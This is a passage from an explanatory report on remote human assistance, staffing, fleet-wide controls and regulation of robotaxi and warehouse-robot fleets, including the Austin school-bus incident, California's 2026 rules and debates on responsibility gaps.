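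People were more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still, whether or not it needed help. More than half of the unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. The screen normally showed an amber border once a car had been stationary for 10 seconds. Without the border, people intervened more often, although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more problems. The border had apparently reassured people that the car had registered the stop, which could be dangerous if the car is wrong. The test without the border always came at the end of a trial, so impatience or tiredness may explain part of the difference.

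In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 participants aged 18 to 28, all new to remote operation, guided one to four simulated cars through motorway roadworks. All the requests in a trial arrived at once, and participants had two minutes to deal with them. They drew a path with the mouse, placed points for the car to follow, or chose a path the software suggested.

| | One request | Two | Three | Four |
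|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (20-point scale) | 5.5 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 9.5 |

Participants missed more requests as the number grew, especially when they had to draw the paths. Choosing a suggested path was the least demanding method, with an average workload of 6.1 compared with 9.7 for drawing. At the normal zoom, getting a car through the roadworks took at least three choices or ten drawn sections. Suggested paths therefore shorten the interaction and raise the fan-out, but only if the car can still work out sensible paths, which it may not be able to do in a truly unfamiliar situation.

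The connection in these trials had no delay and participants had no passengers to talk to, so four simultaneous requests would probably be harder to handle in service. Even without these difficulties, performance got worse with far fewer cars per person than a robotaxi company assigns to each assistant.

High estimates of how many robots one person can supervise usually come from calculation. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help a single robot needed while it learned to handle objects, then estimated that ten such robots would keep one person busy 8.5 per cent of the time on the easiest of four tasks and 30.8 per cent on the most demanding, which involved a test tube. At the higher rate, about 32 robots would occupy a person fully. Nobody ran ten robots together, and the paper warns that these averages do not show how many alerts could arrive at once or how long robots could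 wait for help.

### Staffing figures given to the US Senate

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies about their remote assistants. Only Waymo gave a headcount. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, although some vehicles will be charging or parked.

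This ratio is consistent with the Coventry results because Waymo's assistants don't monitor the cars. They answer a request, usually within seconds, and return to a pool to wait for the next. If each person watched seven cars, Waymo would need about 430 people on duty to monitor the whole fleet, instead of 70. Keeping the number that low depends on the cars recognising when they need help.

The assistants are also not interchangeable. Waymo told Markey in a letter that they can answer only the types of request they are certified for. About half work in the Philippines, while a US team handles collisions, contact with the police and other complex events. Only some of the 70 could therefore respond to a surge in those events.

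Every company refused to disclose how often its assistants step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Without that rate, outsiders can't calculate neglect time or, therefore, fan-out. Waymo's figures give a rough upper limit on the rate. If a request takes 30 seconds, 70 people can answer 8,400 an hour. The fleet's vehicles together drove an average of about 24,000 miles each hour, so the staff could keep up with one request about every three miles. The true rate may be far lower, and Waymo says most requests resolve themselves before an assistant answers.

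Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling as its software improves. If they don't, the 20,000 cars it plans to have by the end of 2027 would need more than 460 assistants on duty at February's ratio of assistants to cars.

The other replies cover working conditions more than numbers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, has its assistants work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, limits shifts to seven and three-quarter hours and requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Neither company published evidence on how its schedule affects mistakes.

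Markey's office was particularly concerned about latency, the delay on the connection. Average one-way latency ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and Waymo's was 250 for its assistants abroad and 150 for those in the US. When an assistant advises a stationary car, a tenth of a second matters much less than the time the request spends in a queue. It matters more when a person drives the car directly, which Tesla allows as a last resort at no more than 10 miles an hour. At that speed, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla didn't disclose its latency.

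### School buses in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic to wait. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, but nobody was hurt, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

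The software had behaved correctly until it received the assistant's answer. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and four human drivers had passed the bus by the time the assistant replied. The incident is good evidence that a person in the loop can make a decision worse, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Waymo hasn't published its assistants' error rate.

The assistant may have made the mistake because of a poor camera view, haste or a misunderstanding of the question, but the NTSB's preliminary findings don't include a cause. Markey's office suggested that the assistant might have lacked a US driving licence or received outdated information because of latency. Both seem less likely, because the assistant worked in Michigan, where Waymo's median delay is 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove off.

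This was one of several incidents with school buses. Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software after earlier ones, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports another incident on 25 March. The published findings mention a wrong answer from an assistant only for the 12 January incident, so the others may have had different causes. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

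A second opinion could have caught the mistake. Suppose assistants wrongly declare a bus inactive once in 100 answers. If a car needed that answer from two people before driving on, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 cases. The second check would take staff time only when the first answer would let the car proceed. It would help less if both people saw the same blurred picture, because they would be more likely to make the same mistake.

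### When a vehicle rejects advice

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles can refuse unsafe advice. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. A car can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect. Checking the answer to a factual question is much harder, because the car asked when its own software could not determine the answer reliably. That is probably why the safeguard did nothing in Austin.

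The car may also reject a person's advice when the advice is good, a possibility Smith raised after the blackout. It is unclear what would then move the car.

The companies describe different approaches in their letters. At Motional, the vehicle stays in its minimal risk condition and staff may drive out to it. Tesla's assistants can take direct control, but only if the automated driving system grants access. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained assistant prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles an hour from the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road onto the shoulder. As of February, nobody had used the tool outside training.

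Rejected advice takes up staff time as well. If cars reject half the advice they receive and each rejection leads to a new request, a problem takes two attempts on average. In the invented fleet, the ordinary load would keep 13 assistants busy instead of 7, but only 12 are on duty. The software should therefore record why it rejected the advice and tell the assistant, who can suggest something different. After a set number of rejections, the case should go to someone with the authority to send a crew.

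### Triage

When requests exceed capacity, someone has to choose which to answer first. Simple rules include "first come, first served" and "shortest job first". Shortest job first minimises the average wait but ignores the consequences of waiting. Suppose one assistant receives three requests at the same time.

| Request | Time to answer | Done after (shortest first) | Done after (ambulance first) |
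|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cabin clean? | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Which way round a parked lorry? | 30 seconds | 40 seconds | 90 seconds |
| How to make way for an ambulance? | 60 seconds | 100 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Average | | 50 seconds | 83 seconds |

A manager who judged the centre by its average response time would prefer the order that delays the ambulance by 40 seconds. Waymo measures its assistants' correctness and handling time, but a centre could do well on both while answering requests in the wrong order. Triage needs to account for harm, such as the number of people a car is holding up, and give emergency vehicles absolute priority.

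A car can also decide whether to join the queue. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), robots weigh the team's waiting time against the potential consequences of failure if they continue alone. When a robot monitors water quality, the operator bears the consequences of both delay and failure. At a dark junction, waiting delays the passenger, but a mistake could injure a cyclist, so the car's comparison has to include the danger to other people.

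### Controls for the whole fleet

People can change thousands of decisions without answering each car separately by changing a rule for the whole fleet, but the rule has to describe the danger accurately. On 6 November 2026, Waymo changed its operating limits to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures. Three days later, three of its cars drove through lanes closed off with cones, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU. tras el ingreso de 11* (2026).

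The dates are uncertain. An official quoted in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) dated an incident involving three cars to 5 November. If both accounts describe the same cars and the official is right, the incident happened before the new limits and can't show whether they worked. On 11 November, Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in all its markets. That rule prevents more trips, but it works even if no one knows where the cones are.

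Slowing dispatch is the most direct remedy for an overloaded assistance centre. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey in its letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, reduces the number of available robotaxis, brings in more staff or transfers requests to another centre. In the invented fleet, 12 assistants can support only 132 cars at the higher request rate, so the operator would have to take 668 of the 800 off the road. Slowing dispatch therefore works best before the queue forms.

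Freezing reassignment keeps each machine on its current task. This helps if a faulty allocator reassigns robots every few seconds, because robots that keep turning round finish nothing. But if 40 cars are already heading for a closed street, a freeze sends all 40 there. Staff therefore need to be able to withdraw tasks they know to be wrong during a freeze. Withdrawing unstarted assignments helped in a similar way in the hospital simulation by Garces and colleagues.

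An orchestrator can also revert to a simple planner, such as one that sends the nearest free car or gives priority to the robots with the longest journeys. This applies the Simplex idea to allocation. The simple planner must already have the fleet's current positions and tasks, and staff must test it regularly, since a backup that nobody has run for a year may not work.

Switching to ranking by longest journey may also require a smaller fleet. In simulations by MIT and Symbotic of a Symbotic-style floor, 120 robots completed about 1,190 tasks under that ranking, while 80 robots completed about 1,380. An operator who switched to it on a crowded floor would do better to park a third of the robots as well. Switching would not help if the fault lay in the map or the position data, because both planners would use the same information.

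### Automatic pauses and the 2010 flash crash

People may notice an overload too late to use any of these controls. Suppose all 800 cars in the invented example are driving when each begins to send requests at random times, on average once every five minutes. Requests initially arrive at 160 a minute, but people can answer only 24 a minute. After one minute, about 120 cars are stopped and waiting for an answer. If a supervisor takes five minutes to find out what is wrong, about 430 cars, more than half the fleet, are stopped by then.

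Financial markets have used automatic pauses for the same reason. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices and stock-index futures plunged within minutes and then largely recovered. At 2:45 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The US market regulators' joint report found that selling pressure had eased during the pause and buying interest had increased.

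This is encouraging evidence that a very short interruption can break a feedback loop between automated systems, but it is only one event, and no one can know what would have happened without the pause. The pause covered one product on one exchange, and many individual shares kept falling after it ended. A pause by one robotaxi company would be limited in the same way, because it wouldn't stop the other traffic on the street.

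The comparison fails in more basic ways for moving machines. Unlike a suspended order, a stopped car takes up space and blocks whatever is behind it. A car also can't safely freeze where it is, because at 50 kilometres an hour it covers about 70 metres in five seconds. New buyers could come forward during the trading pause, but pausing a fleet doesn't bring in new assistants. The 12 assistants in the example would answer two requests in five seconds.

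An automatic pause for a fleet should therefore stop new assignments but leave the driving software running, so that cars already on the road could finish their trips or pull over. If a dispatcher makes assignments every two seconds, a five-second pause would hardly inconvenience anyone and would give software time to check for an obvious fault, such as 50 orders to a dead-end street. An overloaded assistance centre needs a longer pause, because 12 assistants would need 28 minutes to clear a queue of 668 requests even if no new ones came in.

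Warehouses are closer to the trading case because their robots can usually wait safely at the end of their released routes. In both settings, the orchestrator should restart the machines in groups, as Waymo did when it brought its cars back in waves during the blackout.

False alarms also limit how drastic an automatic pause can be. If the software checks for trouble every minute and one check in 1,000 gives a false alarm, it will trigger a pause about 1.4 times a day. Delaying new assignments by a minute that often is a nuisance, but stopping every car in its lane would cause more than one traffic jam a day.

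## Legal powers to redirect, restrict or stop a fleet

During the San Francisco blackout, the city had no formal way to order robotaxis off its streets. Mayor Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the company remove its cars, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing in June.

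Public authorities can hold three powers over a fleet. They can direct its vehicles in an emergency, for example away from a fire. They can limit the operator, perhaps to 200 cars or to daylight hours, or withdraw its permission to operate. An emergency direction must take effect within minutes and ends with the emergency, while a limit may take days to impose and lasts until the operator fixes the problem. Withdrawing permission ends the service, including the parts that work well.

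Until April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, could only suspend or revoke a permit. When cars from the robotaxi company Cruise blocked junctions and emergency crews in August 2023, the department considered both options too drastic and persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. If cars stop at random places, halving a fleet cuts the number of pairs that could block a street together to about a quarter, so a fleet limit can greatly reduce this risk without closing the service.

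### California's rules of April 2026

California's 2024 law AB 1777 called for direct communication channels between emergency officials and robotaxi companies. The state's DMV adopted the detailed rules on 28 April 2026 and gave itself the power to limit fleets. The duties took effect at different times.

| Rule | Start |
|---|---|
| DMV can limit a fleet's size, area or hours | 28 April 2026 |
| Emergency geofences and 30-second answers to officials | 1 July 2026 |
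| Police can issue notices of noncompliance | 1 July 2026 |
| Monthly immobilisation reports for test vehicles | about 26 August 2026 |
| Quarterly immobilisation reports for vehicles in service | quarter from July to September 2026 |

The last two dates assume that the rules took effect on the day of adoption. The Assembly's paper gives 1 January 2026 as the date for notices of noncompliance, but the regulation, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, gives 1 July. The regulation's date applies, and the department hadn't yet adopted the regulation in January.

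Police officers can issue such a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule. The company has to pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the behaviour as dangerous. The notice has no set penalty. The regulation requires the officer to send the DMV a copy, unless the notice was issued at a traffic stop. The Assembly's paper also objects that police don't have to send a copy, which would let a company lose a notice without the DMV finding out, but this is true only of notices issued at traffic stops.

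### Emergency geofences

An emergency geofence is an official's order that a fleet leave or avoid a defined area for a period that the official sets and can extend. The company must send the order to its fleet within two minutes of receiving it. Under California DMV's *Express Terms*, a January 2026 draft of the companion rules for test vehicles, the order can identify the place by an address, a junction or coordinates, so the software may have to turn a single point into an area.

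Before an agency can send its first message, it has to tell the company that it wants to use geofences, and the company then has 30 business days to explain how. An agency that asked on 1 July might have had to wait until mid-August, so the new power may have come too late for the fireworks on 4 July.

An earlier draft of the rule prohibited driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency reopened it. Commenters objected during the consultation that this went beyond AB 1777, and California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) records that the department agreed. The adopted rule only requires the company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

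The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), states that any vehicle already inside "must exit" and that no others may enter. The regulation itself contains no such absolute duty, so a company that sends the instruction in time complies with the two-minute rule even if its cars are stuck. The DMV could still restrict the company under its general power to act against unreasonable risks.

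### A gas leak at six o'clock

Suppose a gas main breaks at 6 p.m. and the fire department orders robotaxis to stay out of several blocks for an hour. The company issues the instruction 110 seconds later, when 54 of its cars are affected.

| Cars | Number | What the orchestrator has to arrange |
|---|---|---|
| Inside, empty | 10 | An open exit for each |
| Inside, with passengers | 8 | An exit and, if the passengers wanted to get out inside, a new drop-off point |
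| Inside, unable to move | 3 | Remote assistance or a crew |
| Heading in to collect passengers | 12 | New pick-up points, or cancellation |
| Heading in with passengers | 6 | Drop-off points outside the area |
| Due to drive through | 15 | Other routes |

At 40 kilometres an hour, a car covers 1.2 kilometres in 110 seconds, so some of the 21 cars inside may have entered after the fire department sent its message.

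The area has three exits, but a fire engine blocks one of them. Because of traffic, only one robotaxi can leave through each of the other two every 30 seconds. If each of the 18 cars that can move picks its nearest exit and 14 pick the same one, that exit takes seven minutes to clear. If the orchestrator sends nine cars to each exit, both clear in four and a half minutes. With a minute for the drive to the exits, the last of these cars leaves shortly after 6:07.

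The other three are still inside the area. If a crew needs half an hour to reach them and tow them away, the area won't be clear until about 6:32, even though the company had complied with the two-minute rule before 6:02. A breakdown in an exit could make the delay much longer. Sam Gebler, president of the San Francisco firefighters' union, told a city hearing that Waymos travel in long lines and that if the first is stuck, "the rest turn into paperweights", KQED reported.

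The twelve cancelled pick-ups go back to the dispatcher as new tasks. If the dispatcher moves each one to the nearest permitted street, the cars may gather at the boundary, where more fire engines are arriving. The 15 rerouted cars may also all take the same detour, so the surrounding streets need a cap on the number of cars too. A hard constraint can keep a learned value function from drawing cars back into the closed blocks, but the software should also leave that hour out of its training data or label it as an emergency.

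People inside the area may be trying to escape the gas by ordering cars. The two-minute rule has no exception for them, so the app should direct them to a pick-up point they can walk to. The rule also doesn't specify where passengers already on board should get out. Driving them past the boundary is usually safest, but not if the exit is blocked and they could walk out in two minutes.

An orchestrator should count a car as inside the zone until the car reports a position outside it. The warehouse standard VDA 5050 applies the same caution when a robot loses permission to be in a zone. The regulation doesn't require the company to tell officials when the last car has left, but a message listing the cars still inside after five and ten minutes would help the fire department more than proof that the instruction went out on time.

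### Officials at the scene

A firefighter may need to move a single car, or keep it still so that it doesn't drive over a hose. The regulation requires a telephone line for emergency officials, answered within 30 seconds by staff who are aware of the vehicle's situation. Officials near the car must also be able to reach those staff within 30 seconds through a voice device. Emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold during the blackout, which would be more than 100 times the limit.

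The remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The regulation sets no time limit for any of these, so the problem may not be solved quickly even if the staff answer quickly.

Some cars have a manual override that lets police and firefighters stop or move them. By the January draft, the department had dropped a requirement that every car have one, and the adopted rule applies only to cars that already do. The others depend on a connection to remote staff, which an earthquake or power cut could break when officials most need it.

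The DMV also requires companies to train and certify remote staff for each type of request, and to describe how they decide how many people to have available. It sets no minimum number of assistants per vehicle. Assistants need a driving licence, but the DMV confirmed to the Assembly's committee that a foreign one counts, so they can work abroad. Remote drivers, who steer or brake the vehicle themselves, need three years with a licence and a good driving record. The law limits working hours only for remote drivers of heavy vehicles, who may drive for up to 11 hours in a 14-hour shift.

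Industry commenters had complained that the draft definitions of remote assistants and drivers didn't match SAE J3016, and the department changed them to match. Makers of driverless lorries disliked the restriction on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, but the department kept it and widened the exceptions.

After the jam of 4 July, Lurie asked the state to make companies prove they are ready for large crowds and changing traffic before it allows them to operate. The city has little authority to set such a standard itself. In Congress, Representative Kevin Mullin proposed a bill that would hold companies accountable for their hotlines and training first responders, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026).

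### Reports of vehicles that stopped together

Before the new rules, the DMV learned about stranded robotaxis from social media and the news. Companies now have to report every immobilisation, including its time, place and duration, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stood on rail tracks. The January draft also requires them to state whether several of their vehicles were immobilised at the same time and blocked a lane within 50 metres of one another. The adopted rules for commercial service refer to the same list.

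That last entry is the closest California comes to measuring a common-cause failure, but it can miss one that stops cars far apart. If a server fault stopped 100 cars, each at least 200 metres from the next, the answer for every car would be "no". Each report gives the time to the minute and coordinates to four decimal places, or about 11 metres, so the department could still find the pattern, but it would have to sort the reports by time and look for the cluster itself.

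The definition of an immobilisation leaves out more. It covers only cases where a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. An earlier draft referred to "manual intervention", which the department made more specific after commenters asked what it involved. Under this definition, a car that blocks a lane for half an hour and then drives on after advice from a remote assistant doesn't count. Of Waymo's 1,593 stops during the blackout, more than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most about 60 would appear in the new reports.

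The immobilisation reports are part of a package that replaced reports of disengagements, in which the self-driving mode switches off. The department agreed with commenters that the disengagement reports included many routine events with no bearing on safety. A count of all stops longer than two minutes would also include routine events, such as ordinary traffic jams, but it would show how often a fleet's vehicles hold up a street without needing a tow.

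### Limits on one operator

The DMV can limit how many cars a company runs each day in a given area, or where, on what types of road, in what weather and at what hours they run. It can also require a person on board. It normally has to give 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. The January draft defines this as a substantial likelihood of severe injury unless the operation is restricted or stopped before an investigation can finish. The company can then ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the limit stays in force meanwhile.

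The department used this power against Waymo on 11 November 2026, when it barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways. It cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Three Waymo cars entered a closed part of Route 101 on 5 November, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

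The order therefore came within a week of the incidents, and the public learned of it on 17 November, six days later. The department said the incidents happened despite a prior restriction and corrective work in the spring, but who imposed that restriction is unclear from the published accounts. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no collision occurred on Route 101. There could still have been an imminent hazard, because that depends on how likely a severe injury is.

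The ban is narrower than a suspension because Waymo's service on ordinary streets continues, with more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo can also keep testing on freeways with trained people at the wheel. To have the ban lifted, it must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

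A limit on road types also changes the orchestrator's work. If a freeway ban lengthens a trip from 20 minutes to 35, the same cars can complete only 57 per cent as many of these trips in the same time, even before counting empty driving. Any pick-up times or values that the dispatcher learned from freeway trips become outdated when the ban takes effect. An operator that obeys the ban but keeps accepting the same number of requests could leave passengers waiting and crowd its cars onto fewer streets. Operators therefore need to test the dispatcher as well as the route planner before applying the change.

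### China's permit freeze

China responded to the Wuhan outage by limiting growth across the industry. In April 2026, three government agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review safety, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, which relied on unnamed sources. Companies could not add robotaxis, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Baidu also had to suspend its service in Wuhan, while its rivals' existing services kept running.

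The freeze left those rivals' existing cars on the road, so passengers would have remained exposed if the cars shared Baidu's fault, whatever it was. It did keep the number of cars that might have the fault from rising while local governments carried out their reviews. It also delayed companies that had done nothing wrong, which is harder to justify the longer a freeze lasts.

China gradually resumed issuing permits after the industry review ended in late June, The Straits Times reported in July. One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. China had also frozen approvals for several months from late 2024, after protests in Wuhan by people who feared for taxi drivers' jobs. Regulators can thus use a freeze to calm the public as well as to prevent accidents. The cause of the outage is still unpublished, so outsiders can't judge whether the review dealt with it. California's freeway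 order, by contrast, specifies the fault and the evidence needed to lift the ban.

### Operators and supervisors in the United Kingdom and Germany

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes licensed operators responsible for detecting and responding to problems during journeys in which nobody on board is in charge of the driving. This would cover a car stranded behind a fire engine, and probably also a dispatch centre's failure to notice that twenty of its cars are stranded there. The Act contains no two-minute geofence duty like California's, though licence or permit conditions could add one.

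The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, without assigning blame or liability. They can demand records and other evidence from companies. After an outage like Wuhan's, an inspector could compare the fleet software, the network and the cars. In June 2025, the government planned to start pilot services in spring 2026 and implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the full licensing system isn't yet in force.

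Since July 2021, German law has required each driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres it proposes. If a fallen tree blocks the lane and the only way round crosses a solid line, the vehicle stops, proposes the manoeuvre and waits for approval. The supervisor must also contact the passengers immediately when the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition. State authorities approve the area where the vehicle may operate.

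The German duties work well for one stopped car but are harder to meet when many stop together, because the law sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. If 100 cars stop and five supervisors spend two minutes on each call, the last passengers wait about 40 minutes for contact. Deactivation wouldn't help, because the cars have already stopped in the road.

### Warehouse robots under the EU Machinery Regulation

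The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers autonomous mobile machinery, which includes many warehouse robots. Each machine must have a supervisory function that sends a human supervisor information about its situation and warns of danger. The supervisor can use this function only to stop or start the machine remotely or move it to a safe position, so reassigning its task requires other software.

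A machine must not operate in autonomous mode if its supervisory function is inactive. This is a sensible precaution for one robot, but if all the robots in a warehouse rely on the same server for supervision, a server outage is a common-cause failure that stops them all. The stoppage would mainly disrupt deliveries, unless a stopped robot blocked an escape route.

The regulation also requires an independent assessment of certain safety components that use machine learning. A learned program that detects people and stops a robot could need this assessment, but a program that only decides which robot collects a case generally would not, because it doesn't perform a safety function. It is less clear how the requirement applies to a whole fleet, because the regulation treats several machines as a single piece of machinery if they are arranged and controlled to work as a whole, and robots under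 one orchestrator arguably fit that description.

### Rules for the orchestrator and rules for the machine

Most of these rules concern one machine at a time, even when the danger comes from the fleet.

| Rule | What it mainly reaches |
|---|---|
| California's emergency geofence | Orchestrator, which has to redirect the fleet |
| California's limits on fleet size or area | Orchestrator, which has to work with fewer cars or roads |
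| California's override and notices of noncompliance | Single car |
| China's permit freeze | Companies' growth, with no direct effect on their software |
| United Kingdom's operator licence | Operator, probably including its orchestrator |
| Germany's technical supervisor | Single car |
| EU supervisory function | Single machine |

California's definition of the driving task excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destinations. A company must certify that its cars are designed to obey traffic law while driving, but it does not have to certify that its dispatcher avoids sending too many cars to one street. The DMV's definition of cybersecurity includes "backend logistics", so the rules cover protection against an attack that causes a traffic jam, like the one on Yandex Taxi. They do not cover a jam that the dispatcher causes without an attack, at least until the DMV finds that the operation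 has become an unreasonable risk.

Record-keeping rules have a similar gap. California requires each car to store sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. But the orchestrator may have decided to send the car to that street ten minutes earlier. Germany's law goes a little further. If there is an accident or malfunction, the stored data must include commands the vehicle received from outside, though these don't show why the orchestrator chose that car.

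The DMV can close much of this gap without a new regulation. It can ask a company for all the factors that contributed to an incident, and the list of items it may request is open-ended. So it could request the dispatcher's scores, the tasks the dispatcher assigned and the times when staff entered road closures. A company that fails to answer risks its permit, but it can supply these records only if it kept them.

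## Who is responsible for a fleet decision

A regulator that obtains a dispatcher's records can find out what the software did, but someone still has to decide who should be held responsible for it.

Suppose a robotaxi company's orchestrator predicts that a concert will end soon. With a single command, it sends three empty cars to wait in a narrow one-way street that roadworks have closed at the far end. The city announced the closure that morning, but nobody at the company entered it into the software. The cars stop one behind another and send requests for remote assistance. Four minutes later, an ambulance turns in behind them on its way to a stroke patient further down the street. The remote assistants are busy and don't answer until ten minutes after the cars stopped. The cars then take two more minutes to pull into a yard, delaying the ambulance by eight minutes in total. The patient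 survives with a permanent disability that earlier treatment might have prevented.

"Who is responsible?" can mean four different things here.

| Kind of responsibility | Question | Possible answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | What brought about the delay? | The command, the roadworks, the missing closure and the late answers |
| Moral | Who deserves blame? | A manager who knew that nobody was checking closures |
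| Legal | Who has to pay or face a penalty? | The company or an insurer, depending on the country |
| Accountability | Who has to explain the decision and face consequences? | The company |

The answers can differ. The road crew helped cause the delay but did nothing wrong, and an insurer may have to pay without having caused anything. The company owes the patient an explanation even before anyone knows whether it was at fault.

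### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument has four main steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose a different action.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so its maker can't predict what it will do in a particular situation.
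3. The operator can't supervise a machine that works too fast or has more information than a person does.
4. Some harms are therefore outside the control of both maker and operator, and it would be unjust to hold either responsible.

In one of his examples, software that learns to control a group of lifts leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The software resembles a fleet orchestrator because it centrally assigns machines to requests, and the long wait is a case of starvation caused by that assignment.

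The second step depends on how the company trains its dispatcher. Engineers can test a dispatcher on a simulated concert before putting it into service if its values stay fixed for a week, as they did in DiDi's early dispatchers. If the values change every few seconds, nobody can test the exact version that will be running on the night of the concert. The third step is convincing for single commands, since no one can check every assignment in a large fleet.

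According to *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disputes the first step. He argues that a military commander who can't control what an autonomous weapon does still controls the risk of harm, and that this is enough for responsibility. Similarly, the robotaxi company couldn't have predicted this blocked street, but it could have predicted that a dispatcher scoring each car separately would sometimes send too many to one place. Matthias rejects answers based on statistics because a low error rate doesn't rule out errors. That standard seems too strict. A haulier who skips brake inspections is to blame for a crash even if he couldn't have predicted which lorry would fail.

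Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons and considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned of the weapon's limits and can't foresee everything it will learn. The commanding officer's order doesn't determine which target the weapon chooses. The machine can't be held responsible because it can't suffer, so nothing done to it would count as punishment. Sparrow also argues that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

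In the ambulance case, the corresponding candidates are the programmers, the operations manager and the orchestrator. But Sparrow limits his argument to machines far more autonomous than those in use when he wrote. He compares existing weapons to long-range artillery, where the officer accepts the risk that a shell may miss and remains responsible if it does. A dispatcher that picks the highest score from a table is much closer to artillery than to the machines he worries about, so by his account the manager who put it into service could still be responsible.

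### Replies to the gap argument

Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* responds to Matthias and denies that there is a gap. As Oimann and Tollon explain, Tigard sees responsibility as a set of flexible practices that include asking for reasons as well as assigning blame. The patient can demand that the company explain the command, and the city can demand changes, whether or not they find someone to blame.

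Peter Königs accepts that gaps may arise but doesn't think they matter much. According to Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, he limits them to harms that nobody caused through carelessness or malice. By that test, the ambulance case has no gap, because the company had the whole day to enter a published closure. There might be one if a burst water main had closed the street a minute before the cars arrived and the company had taken every reasonable precaution.

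Champagne objects that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is, but this doesn't settle how serious the problem is. He also argues that a company can't foresee or limit what a truly autonomous machine will do. That argument depends on the machine having something like free will, and it is weak when applied to a dispatcher, because the dispatcher's owner can cap the number of cars on a street.

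A gap could still leave people dissatisfied. John Danaher, whose work Oimann and Tollon also discuss, argues that people strongly want to punish someone for a harm, and that machines will increasingly leave them without a proper target. The patient's family might want a person punished even after the company had explained everything and paid.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the real difficulty is having too many responsible people. He holds that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be disrespectful to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. By this standard, the engineers, the operations manager and the assistants would probably all have to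 answer to the patient. Even people who contributed only a little would have to answer, though their duty may be weaker.

According to Oimann and Tollon, these philosophers often talk past one another because they start from different ideas of responsibility. Matthias and Sparrow ask whether a person had the necessary control, while Tigard starts from how people hold one another responsible. Evidence that no engineer could have predicted the command therefore matters a great deal to Matthias and much less to Tigard.

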